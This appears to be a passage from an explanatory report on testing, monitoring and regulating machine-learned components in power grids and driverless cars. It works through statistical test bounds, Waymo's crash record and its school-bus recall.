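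A fleet must drive more miles to show that it matches human drivers when the human death rate is lower. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives an early estimate of 1.10 for the 2025 rate, which requires about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. If that rate held, the requirement would rise to about 303 million miles.

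According to EVwire, Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 220 million miles by the end of March 2026 and were adding over 4 million a week. At that pace, they would have passed the required 272 million around the end of June. But Waymo could drive that far only by putting its cars into service, so the total came too late to inform the decision to deploy them. The requirement also assumes no deaths in those miles, and a single death would raise it to about 431 million.

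### Ten extreme days

The forecaster has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose ten years of records contain ten days of extreme weather, and the forecast error stayed within the reserve on all ten. For so few trials, the exact formula is better than 3/n:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The forecaster could fail on a quarter of extreme days and still have a 5% chance of this perfect record. To show that it fails on at most 1 extreme day in 200, the operator would need about 600 such days without a failure. At one extreme day a year, that would require about 600 years of records.

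Even the 26% bound assumes ten independent trials. If the ten days came from three storms, and the forecaster tends to do equally well or badly throughout a storm, the records are closer to three trials than ten. With three trials, the upper bound is 63%.

Waiting for more data will therefore not work in either example. Developers can learn more from fewer trials in several ways, each of which replaces some of the missing data with an assumption.

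### Testing chosen scenarios

Most miles of driving are uneventful and reveal little about how a car handles danger. In scenario-based testing, engineers stage the dangerous situations directly and combine the results:

crashes per mile = sum over scenarios of (encounters per mile × chance of a crash per encounter)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once every 10,000 miles. A car would have to drive 3 million miles to meet 300 such pedestrians, but a team with a dummy and a closed track could stage 300 encounters in a few weeks. If the car stops in all 300 tests, its chance of a crash per encounter is at most 1%, so this scenario adds at most one crash per million miles.

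The result depends on the team's estimate of how often pedestrians step out and on whether the track resembles a street. It leaves out any scenario the team did not think of. Repeating an identical run 300 times adds very little evidence, so the team has to vary the speed, the light, the dummy and when it appears.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried out a framework for such testing by an independent party. They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system had 6 of the 14 driving competencies they looked for. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also exposed dangerous scenarios that no one had known about.

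These results do not carry over to commercial robotaxis, which run different software. The method also has not been tried on its hardest use, judging a system that is about as safe as a human driver. That is where a test is needed, because a few days of ordinary driving would expose a system that crashes every 330 miles.

### Sampling rare events more often

A simulator can make rare events common and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each simulated failure counts in proportion to how much more often the event occurs in reality than in the test:

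weight = probability in real traffic / probability in the test

Suppose a pedestrian steps out in 1 of every 10,000 real encounters with a parked van, and the simulator makes this happen in half of its simulated encounters. Each of those encounters gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. If the car crashes in 50 of them out of 2,000 simulated encounters in total, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 2,000, or 5 per million encounters. A simulator that copied real traffic would have needed about 10 million encounters to produce the same 50 crashes.

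The estimated crash rate depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000. If pedestrians step out three times as often as that, the true crash rate is three times the estimate, and running the simulator for longer will not reveal the mistake. The estimate also leaves out any event that the simulator never generates, however common it is on the road.

For the forecaster, a developer could simulate thousands of cold days and weight them by how often such days occur. But the estimate of how often they occur also comes from the records. Ten extreme days in ten years are consistent with a long-run average between about 5 and 18 per decade, so the estimated number of failures could be wrong by a factor of two even if the simulation is accurate.

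### Real hardware in a simulated world

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real braking computer to a simulator. The simulator supplies the camera images, the computer sends brake commands, and the simulated car slows down. This can expose faults that a test of the software alone would miss. For example, if the computer gets hot and delivers each detection 0.2 seconds late, a car at 50 km/h travels another 2.8 metres before braking. Engineers can run thousands of emergencies this way without endangering anyone.

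The test relies on the simulator affecting the component as the real world would. For instance, a simulator that leaves out the suspension will never tip the car's nose down under braking, so it cannot reproduce a case where that tilt makes the detector stop detecting a pedestrian.

Stewart and colleagues warn of similar gaps when developers use simulated data to train models for the grid. Unlike real data, simulated data has no missing timestamps or faulty sensor readings, and it often leaves out unusual cases that the researcher had not considered. A model trained on it can therefore have weaknesses that appear only in operation. They also warn that inaccuracies and tolerances in a simulation can add up to around 10%. For a net load of 70 GW, that would be 7 GW, more than twice the operator's reserve. The 10% figure comes from a 2015 conference paper on connecting solar panels to the grid,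 so it is a reason to measure each simulator's error rather than assume the same value for all of them.

The danger is greatest when a developer trains and tests a component on the same simulator, because the component can then pass by fitting the simulator's mistakes. Developers can check a simulator by recreating recorded events in it. If a detector first finds a pedestrian at 30 metres in the simulator but at 24 metres in the matching road recordings, the simulator overstates the detection distance by about 6 metres. Stewart and colleagues recommend combining gradual field trials with tests on a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a particular grid.

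### Running the component without control

A component can also run on live data while people or an older system keep making the decisions, which engineers often call shadow mode. The forecaster could produce a forecast every day for a year without anyone using it, and staff could compare each one with the actual net load. This works well for a forecaster because the weather and most customers behave the same whether or not anyone uses the forecast. But a one-year trial would include only about one extreme day.

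Engineers can collect evidence much faster with the detector. If 100,000 cars each drive 30 km a day with the detector running in the background, they cover 3 million km daily, and engineers can examine every case in which the driver braked and the detector found nothing. But the recordings cannot show what would have happened if the planner had acted, such as whether the car behind could have stopped if a false detection had triggered the brakes.

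The Southwest Power Pool, a US grid operator, has planned something similar for a tool that speeds up studies of new power stations. These studies now take 18 to 27 months, and the tool could cut that by up to 80%. According to Stewart and colleagues, applicants will still be able to choose a conventional study, which gives engineers a baseline.

A parallel trial also shows whether staff can work with a tool. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists what control-room staff need before they will accept a tool. It must be accurate, give a clear message, be available around the clock, and let them take manual control if it malfunctions. A year in shadow mode can measure accuracy and availability. Testing manual takeover requires a separate drill, because a tool in shadow mode does not control anything.

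### The TAIGR programme

Utilities have no established independent test for learned components. At a workshop Idaho National Laboratory held with the industry, many vendors acknowledged that they had no systematic way to evaluate the risks of their own AI products. To fill this gap, the laboratory has launched Testing for AI Grid Resilience, a programme described in its announcement, *TAIGR*.

The programme is voluntary and follows the model of CyTRICS, under which the US Department of Energy tests industrial control equipment for security weaknesses. The same department also funds a related project, AMARANTH, on the safety and resilience of AI. The laboratory also has a full-scale test grid that can run at up to 138 kilovolts, so researchers can test how a learned controller affects real equipment without putting customers at risk.

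When Idaho National Laboratory announced the programme, its working groups still had to develop the test procedures. The announcement includes no results and no pass mark, so a utility cannot use it as evidence about a particular product. The test grid would suit a relay or a voltage controller better than it would suit the forecaster, whose main difficulty is a shortage of extreme days.

### Robotaxi and human crash rates

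Robotaxis have by far the largest record of any learned system in these two industries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the most recent comparison with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal. Waymo's own study, it covers 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction in crash rate relative to human drivers was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

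Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*, which they have submitted to a journal. They compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, driven from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. They excluded freeways.

Robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers fail to report many real crashes to the police. To make the records comparable, three researchers read 736 reports from all the companies and judged each time whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They set aside 78% as too minor. Of the rest, 64 involved a driverless Waymo car.

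| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hits the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Is hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involves a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
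| Involves a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |
| Fatal | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 (no interval given) |

A ratio of 0.32 means that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile. The human totals are so large that the width of each interval depends almost entirely on n, the number of Waymo crashes:

95% interval ≈ rate ratio × e^(±1.96/√n)

With 64 crashes, the true ratio could plausibly be 1.28 times higher or lower than the estimate, so the overall reduction is well established. For cyclists, there were only 3 crashes, so the ratio could plausibly be 3.1 times higher or lower, which is too uncertain to show whether Waymo's cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where it had two crashes.

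### Objections to the comparison

Critics object that the human baseline includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a robotaxi could beat the average and still drive worse than a sober, careful person. Teoh and colleagues accept that crashing less often than humans is not enough to make a fleet safe. They reply that comparisons with average drivers and with careful drivers are both legitimate, and that theirs is with the way people actually drive. The baseline also includes older cars without modern driver aids, but this seems to matter less. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the newest cars.

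Location is harder to correct for. The human figures for San Francisco include Oakland and other nearby areas where Waymo did not operate. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for speed limits because no one publishes the miles driven at each limit. They consider the wider region a reasonable comparison, since people drive throughout it.

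Another objection is that Waymo kept changing its software during the count, so the 64 crashes belong to many versions. Teoh and colleagues point to earlier studies that found rates 64% and 55% lower than for human drivers, and take them as a sign that Waymo stayed about as safe while its technology and territory changed. They limit their conclusions to the cars and places they studied. A steady record is some evidence that the company tests its updates well, but little evidence that the cars will be safe on new kinds of road. The closed-lane incidents of 2026 happened on freeways, and the study includes no freeway miles. Counting each software version separately would not be a practical solution, because at 4 million miles a week, a single version would need 68 weeks to reach 272 million miles.

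The absence of deaths in the study is weak evidence that Waymo's vehicles are less deadly than human drivers. Human drivers in these areas had about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so they would have had about 1.1 in the distance Waymo drove. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have a one-in-three chance of recording none. Teoh and colleagues base their conclusions on all crashes and on injuries, which are common enough to compare; injury crashes are nearly 70 times as frequent as fatal ones. But a fleet could avoid minor injuries and still have a rare flaw that causes fatal crashes.

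Serious injuries are a useful compromise measure. EVwire reports Waymo's claim that its vehicles had 94% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over 220 million miles, or 45 fewer. That implies about 3 such crashes instead of about 48. Even allowing for the uncertainty in such a small count, the reduction would be over 80%. These are company figures, though Waymo publishes its data and methods.

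Injury comparisons make driverless cars look safer than they should because some of these cars are empty when they crash. In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, no one was in the Waymo car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering all operators, estimates the size of this effect. Someone was injured in 66% of the human drivers' crashes and 28% of the driverless cars' crashes, a gap of 38 percentage points. When Jang counted only driverless cars with people inside, the share rose to 44% and the gap shrank to 22 points, so empty cars account for about 42% of the original gap. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge the bias but note that having fewer people at risk can be a real benefit, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it out.

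The crash descriptions are also a weak source, because the companies write them. Teoh and colleagues required two of the three researchers to agree on each judgement and counted every "maybe" as a crash the police would have heard about. This guards against careless reading but not against a slanted description. When Jang had a language model read such descriptions, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which contact-point data showed the automated vehicle hitting something else. Human readers may do better, but the finding that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead at a low rate should not rest on the descriptions alone. Jang's analysis of rear-end crashes used the contact data and still found that driverless cars were much less often the striking vehicle.

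On balance, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes and injuries per mile on city streets than human drivers. This evidence does not cover other companies, which publish little or no mileage, and it cannot help a developer assess a car that has not yet carried passengers.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

No single test is enough, so developers combine several in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The assurance argument of ISO/PAS 8800 can serve as the part of the safety case that covers a machine-learned component.

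UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, requires a safety case for autonomous products. It lists many topics that the safety case must address, but it doesn't set a required number of test miles or a pass mark. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems, including how to build the safety case from the results. A developer can use ISO/TS 5083 to plan the tests and UL 4600 to look for gaps in the safety case.

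Here is one claim for the car with the object detector, with invented results:

| Part of the argument | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On city streets in daylight, when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van and there is room to stop, the car fails to stop at most 1 time in 100 |
| Track tests | 600 runs at varied speeds, with no failures |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | 20,000 runs on the real braking computer, with no late brake commands |
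| Assumption | The runs are independent, so the upper bound is 3/600 = 0.5% |
| Doubt | The track team used only 12 different dummies |

Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater because it is enough to defeat the claim even though every result in the table is true. If the detector's mistakes depend mainly on what a person looks like, repeating a test 50 times with the same dummy adds almost no evidence. The team then effectively has 12 trials instead of 600, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to 22%. Simulation does not solve this problem if the simulator uses a small set of digital pedestrians.

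Shadow mode could answer it. Suppose the developer has recordings of 3,000 different people stepping into the road, and the detector found every one in time. The chance of a late detection is then at most 0.1%. The track tests now only have to show that the car stops after the detector finds someone. If the planner keeps braking even when the detector loses the person, this depends much less on the dummy's appearance. Adding the 0.1% to the bound from the track tests gives 0.6%, which is within the claim, with a combined confidence of at least 90%. Neither set of tests could support the claim alone, because the recordings don't test braking and the track tests include too few kinds of pedestrian.

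Leveson, who helped develop STPA, has criticised safety cases because people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. Writing down the doubts partly remedies this, and works better if the team gives the job to someone who gains nothing from an early launch. Some doubts will remain, such as whether the 3,000 people resemble those in the next city, and the developer has to keep checking them after the car goes on sale.

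The forecaster's safety case needs a different structure because ten extremely cold days are too few to show that its forecasts are reliable in such weather, and simulated days depend on the same few records. The operator can instead claim that the grid will have enough reserve on such days even if the forecast is badly wrong. The evidence for that claim is a minimum reserve set without using the model, a record of how quickly the spare plants start in the cold, and a drill in which staff run the grid for an evening without the forecaster.

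## Monitoring, fallback and changes after deployment

The evidence in the forecaster's safety case can go out of date. A spare plant that started within 90 minutes last winter may take two hours after another year of wear, and the staff who ran the grid without the forecaster in a drill may have left since. Someone has to notice such changes after deployment, decide what the system does in the meantime, and make sure updates do not create new hazards.

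### What to watch

| What to watch | Net-load forecaster | Object detector |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs unlike the training data | A temperature below any in the training records | Images hazier than almost all the training images |
| Rising error | The gap between forecast and actual net load, by season and hour | Objects that the radar tracked and the camera missed |
| Near misses | An evening that ended with less than 0.5 GW of reserve unused | Full braking with less than a second to spare |
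| Broken assumptions of the safety case | Spare plants take longer than 90 minutes to start | Cars approved for daylight are still driving after dark |

A pedestrian detector's misses usually leave no record, so engineers have to rely on indirect signs, such as disagreements with the radar or pedestrians whom the detector first reports at very short range. These signs fail when the detector and the radar both miss the same person.

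Monitoring the inputs can also miss a change in demand. Stewart and colleagues point out that a data centre's electricity use depends on its computing work, not the weather or the time of day. The temperature and the date can therefore look ordinary on an evening when several data centres start large jobs, and only the forecast error will show the change.

### An alarm for rising error

Suppose the forecaster's weekly error has averaged 2% over a long period of good performance, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the weekly figures vary) of 0.4 percentage points. Engineers often set the alarm three standard deviations above the average:

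alarm limit = 2% + 3 × 0.4% = 3.2%

If the weekly errors are independent and normally distributed, ordinary variation will set off this alarm about once in 740 weeks, or 14 years. But the alarm is slow to detect a small drift. If heat pumps raise the true average error to 2.4%, the chance of an alarm in any week is 2.3%, so the operator would wait 44 weeks on average. Averaging the errors four weeks at a time halves the standard deviation and lowers the limit to 2.6%, which cuts the average wait to about 25 weeks.

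A weekly average error can also hide an evening when the grid runs short of power. When the grid ran 1 GW short, the forecast was 70 GW and the actual net load was 74 GW, an error of 5.4%. An error of that size in one of the week's 168 hours raises the average by only 0.02 percentage points. The operator therefore needs a second alarm that compares each evening's under-forecast with the reserve.

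Engineers should also calculate the limit from the errors in a fixed period. If they update it every month from the latest errors, a slow drift will raise the limit along with the error.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor that checks every input has a harder problem, because abnormal inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of inputs are abnormal, and the monitor catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the normal ones. For 10,000 inputs:

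| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 abnormal inputs | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 normal inputs | 495 | 9,405 |

share of alarms that are right = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

About five alarms in six are false. Catching all 100 abnormal inputs would raise the share of correct alarms to only 17%, but cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.5% of normal inputs would raise it to 66%.

Whether 16% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. The forecaster makes 24 hourly forecasts a day, so this monitor would raise about one false alarm daily, and an analyst could check it in a few minutes. A camera that takes ten images a second would produce a false alarm about every two seconds, so the car cannot brake for each one. The developer could require several flags in a row, but successive images are taken in the same light and often lead to the same mistake.

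A second check can remove many false alarms when there is time for one. The school district in Austin, Texas, uses cameras on its buses to catch drivers who pass illegally. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* describes how software selects possible violations, staff at the company Bus Patrol filter the footage, and the district's police decide whether to send a citation.

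### How well monitors perform

Published results vary widely. The monitor in the example would score 0.28 on F1, a common measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms. The detector built by Shi and colleagues for manipulated demand readings scored far higher on a similar measure, but only in software tests. In live operation, MISO's model missed its high-risk days.

For driving, researchers use SegmentMeIfYouCan, a public benchmark of road photographs containing objects that the usual training data leave out. A simple monitor flags pixels that a model classifies with low confidence. When set to catch 95% of the pixels in the unexpected objects, it also flags about 72% of all other pixels. Mask2Anomaly, a method from 2023, reduces this to about 15%, still three times the rate in the example. Both figures are for single images, so they don't show how often a moving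 car would raise a false alarm.

The 95% figure also depends on which abnormal inputs the tester chose, because a monitor that detects a sofa on the road may still miss wildfire smoke.

### Fallbacks and their hazards

After an alarm, the system may need a fallback, which is a simpler behaviour that does not depend on the learned component. The forecaster's fallback could be last week's net load at the same hour, adjusted for temperature. If this method's errors are 1.5 times as large, the operator needs 4.5 GW of reserve instead of 3 GW for the same protection. The extra 1.5 GW must be available and have time to start. If the spare plants take 90 minutes to start, an operator who switches methods at 17:15 for an 18:00 peak gets a worse forecast and no extra reserve in time. The simple method may also use the same weather feed, and would then offer little protection against false weather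 data.

Grid operators are also exploring learned models for setting the reserve. When the Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) met five other operators from Europe and the United States in September 2024, most of the group were doing so, according to AEMO's *Knowledge sharing brief AI in power systems*. If one model supplies both the forecast and the reserve, the fallback has to replace both, because a simple forecast combined with a reserve calculated for a more accurate one would leave the grid short more often.

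A driverless car's usual fallback is to slow down, pull over or stop. Stopping can be hazardous. During the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, stopped Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews. On a freeway, a car that brakes gently (at 2 m/s²) from 100 km/h needs about 14 seconds and 190 metres to stop. If it stops in a traffic lane, every driver behind has to notice it in time. Leaving at the next exit would be safer, but the car needs working perception to get there. A developer can reduce this problem by giving the car a second, simpler system, such as a radar that can follow the vehicle ahead.

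In a car with a human driver, the object detector could fall back to switching itself off and showing a warning light. This avoids false braking in heavy rain, but it removes automatic braking when the driver is least able to see. Braking with radar alone may be better, even if the radar detects fewer pedestrians.

Engineers also have to decide when the system may switch back from the fallback. If the monitor's reading hovers around the threshold, the control room could get a different kind of forecast every hour. Requiring several hours without an alarm before the switch prevents this. Staff should also use the fallback at scheduled times, because a method that no one has used for two years may rely on old data or an expired password.

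### People as a safeguard

Many designs rely on a person to notice when the learned component is wrong. NERC's 2024 white paper on machine learning has a chapter on human factors, the study of how people work with technology. The main problems here are that people may trust the tool too much, lose the skill to work without it, or have too little time to step in.

A wrong automated suggestion can mislead even an experienced reviewer. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The most experienced readers chose the right category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from about 80% to 20%. A grid dispatcher's job is different, but a dispatcher reviewing a plausible but wrong reserve recommendation on a busy evening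 could easily accept it.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied loss of skill at four Polish endoscopy centres in 2025. Doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced an AI aid, and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the two groups may explain part of the fall. Stewart and colleagues worry that growing reliance on AI could similarly leave people without an understanding of the power grid. Grid staff could maintain their skill by preparing the forecast by hand one day a month.

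The firmest limit on using a person as the fallback is the time they need to respond. In a simulator study published in 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton found that drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to take back control from an automated car in non-urgent conditions. At 50 km/h, a car covers 28 to 360 metres in that time, while firm braking would stop it in 14 metres. A driver therefore cannot be the fallback for emergency braking. A grid dispatcher has enough time to act as the fallback if an alert arrives 25 minutes before the last chance to order power from a plant.

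An assessor can measure how well people supervise a tool. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory trained operators from four utilities in a simulator and periodically asked them questions to test their situational awareness. For the forecasting tool, a trainer could ask staff at 16:00 how far solar output is from the forecast. If staff who use the tool give worse answers than staff who work without it, the grid operator should not count on them to catch the tool's mistakes.

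### Changes that bypass the change process

NERC's standard CIP-010 already requires utilities to keep a configuration baseline for protected systems, which records details such as software versions, open network ports and security patches. Staff must authorise and document any change to that baseline.

A learned component can change without changing the utility's baseline, which records software versions, ports and patches. Suppose the forecaster runs on its supplier's servers and the utility's own software only downloads the results. When the supplier replaces the model, the baseline stays the same, but tomorrow's forecast may be 2 GW lower. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* describes this gap and two similar ones, in which a vendor turns on a new feature in an approved product or an employee connects an approved tool to a new data source. Ampyx Cyber sells advice on such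 problems, but the gap follows from what the baseline records. The gap is smaller when the model is installed as versioned software on a protected device, because replacing the model then changes the baseline.

Ampyx Cyber recommends starting with an inventory of AI tools, including those outside the CIP standards, and of their data and connections. For each tool, the utility can also record the model version, the period its training data covers, the thresholds, and who must approve changes. A contract can require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available.

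The utility can also detect an unannounced update by sending the forecaster the same 50 days of stored data every night and comparing the forecasts. Any difference beyond rounding means something has changed. This works less well for a language model, whose answers often vary from one run to the next.

Before accepting an update, the utility should compare the old and new versions on each of its most difficult past days. An update that lowers the average error from 2.0% to 1.9% could still double the error on the five coldest evenings. The new version can then run in shadow mode until staff trust it enough to switch.

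### Waymo and the school buses

A software update on 20 August 2025 introduced a fault that could make Waymo's cars drive on when they should have waited for a school bus, according to the recall report that Waymo filed with NHTSA. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars also have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. This feature had not caused the behaviour before the update, which changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users. After the change, the software could wrongly classify a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car would then drive on while the lights were still flashing.

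Testing the new prediction method alone might not have exposed this hazard, which arose from combining the method with an older feature. Waymo does not say whether the component it changed used machine learning, but the same problem can occur whenever a developer retrains one component and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
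| 22 September | Waymo's field monitoring records the first event that the company later links to the defect |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| 20 November | Austin's school district demands that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
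| 11 December–14 January 2026 | At least five more incidents occur in Austin |
| 25 March | Another Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Austin |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

NHTSA's investigation followed media reports that a car in Atlanta, also on 22 September, had driven around the front of a stopped bus and near students who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) notes that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week and judges that similar incidents had probably happened before.

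Waymo's monitoring worked to some extent. Its engineers noticed a rising rate of illegal passes and found a cause in October. But Waymo did not decide to issue a fix until 38 days after the first known event, and the fix took until day 56 to reach every car. Waymo links 12 citations from that period to the defect and reports no collisions.

### Incidents after the fix

The first complaint from Austin ISD, the school district, is weaker evidence against Waymo's software fix than it seems, because some of the cars involved may not have had the fix. In a letter to Waymo, the district counted five violations after the company's assurance on 5 November that the updates were in place, including one with a student still in the road. The fix did not reach the whole fleet until 17 November. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it had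 stopped driving at the times the district had named. In December, Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers did.

A late rollout cannot explain the violations of 11, 13 and 19 December. Fox 7 Austin reported that by mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* gives a slightly earlier count of at least 22, with children visible in seven of the videos.

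The incident of 12 January had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus that was picking up students, and its software sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, one of them following the Waymo car.

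The car was already in a safe state, and a human mistake took it out of that state. The November fix could have worked exactly as intended and still not have prevented this. One possible requirement is:

*A car that has stopped for a possible school bus may move on only when two remote workers agree that it is safe, or when the sensors show that the lights are off and the stop arm is folded.*

This would make some cars wait longer behind parked buses, and two workers who see the same poor image may make the same mistake. It would still have stopped a single wrong answer from releasing the car.

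The violations continued after January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added the 25 March incident to its investigation.

### The query of November 2026

NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to find the causes of the later incidents.

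NHTSA's query does not mean the agency has found that Waymo's fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, adds that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Without that total and the number of buses the cars met, the fact that most incidents came after the fix is little evidence of whether the cars improved. Suppose there were 20 incidents in 20,000 encounters before the fix and 30 in 120,000 afterwards. Then 60% of the incidents came after the fix, but the rate fell from 1 in 1,000 encounters to 1 in 4,000. If the cars met only 30,000 buses after the fix, the rate did not fall. Even in the favourable case, cars would have passed stopped buses 30 times after the company had declared the remedy complete.

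Waymo's reply has the same gap. The absence of citations since March is a good sign, but a pass leads to a citation only if a camera on the bus records it and the police follow up, and few school buses run in summer.

It is also unclear how Waymo's cars compare with human drivers. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimates that they may break school-bus laws about ten times as often as people do. When Austin's school district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, Waymo had received 24, or about 0.34%. If Waymo's cars made up less than 0.34% of the vehicles that met the district's stopped buses, they did worse than other drivers. The district also says that about 98% of the people it cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. That figure is less useful for comparison because Waymo's fleet counts as one owner with many cars,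 and each car meets more buses than a typical commuter does.

### What would show that the fix works

The most useful figure is the number of illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, for each software version. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA requested the data needed to calculate this rate, including the number of stopped school buses each car has met and the software version in each incident. It also requested the time of any request for remote help, every relevant change since March 2020, and any changes planned for the next 120 days. The planned changes matter because a later update could undo the fix.

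Waymo could collect this evidence quickly. Suppose its cars meet one stopped school bus every 1,000 miles. At two million miles a week, they would have 2,000 encounters a week, so three school weeks without an illegal pass would put the rate of illegal passes below 1 in 2,000 encounters with 95% confidence. The result would hold only if the encounters included enough different streets, buses and light conditions.

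Someone outside Waymo should also count the incidents. Austin's bus cameras record passes whether or not Waymo's software registers them, so the district and Waymo could compare their lists. Each incident on either list should be traced to a cause, because fixing the software's prediction problem still leaves children at risk if remote staff give wrong answers.

Finally, Waymo should set the required rate before it looks at the results, and limit its driving until the cars meet that rate. Waymo told NHTSA that it restricted its driving in 2026 because of construction zones, and NHTSA records similar limits for flooded roads. The school district had asked for Waymo cars to stay off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and again in the afternoon. The car that passed the bus on 12 January did so at 7:55, within the morning period.

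## Who requires an assessment, and who checks it

No federal regulator had to approve Waymo's school-bus fix before the company sent it to its cars. NHTSA could only ask questions and press for a recall afterwards. In Europe, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A grid operator usually faces neither kind of check when it installs a new forecasting model.

The table shows the main duties as of November 2026.

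| | Binding now | Scheduled | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids in the EU | Rules on reserves and the N-1 rule | AI Act duties for some safety components, from 2 December 2027 | Technical standards for the AI Act, most of them unfinished |
| Grids in the US | NERC reliability and cybersecurity standards | No AI-specific rule | NIST AI Risk Management Framework |
| Vehicles in the EU | Type approval before sale | UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving, late January 2027 at the earliest | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
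| Vehicles in Great Britain | Type approval before sale | Automated Vehicles Act in full, planned for the second half of 2027 | The same ISO standards |
| Vehicles in the US | Crash reports and recalls | A standard for automatic braking, which NHTSA adopted in 2024 with a 2029 deadline | NHTSA guidance, now under revision |

### The AI Act and electricity supply

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include safety components in the management of electricity supply and road traffic. The provider, usually the developer, must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and monitor the system after sale. For infrastructure systems, the provider checks its own compliance before the sale, and national authorities can inspect the system later.

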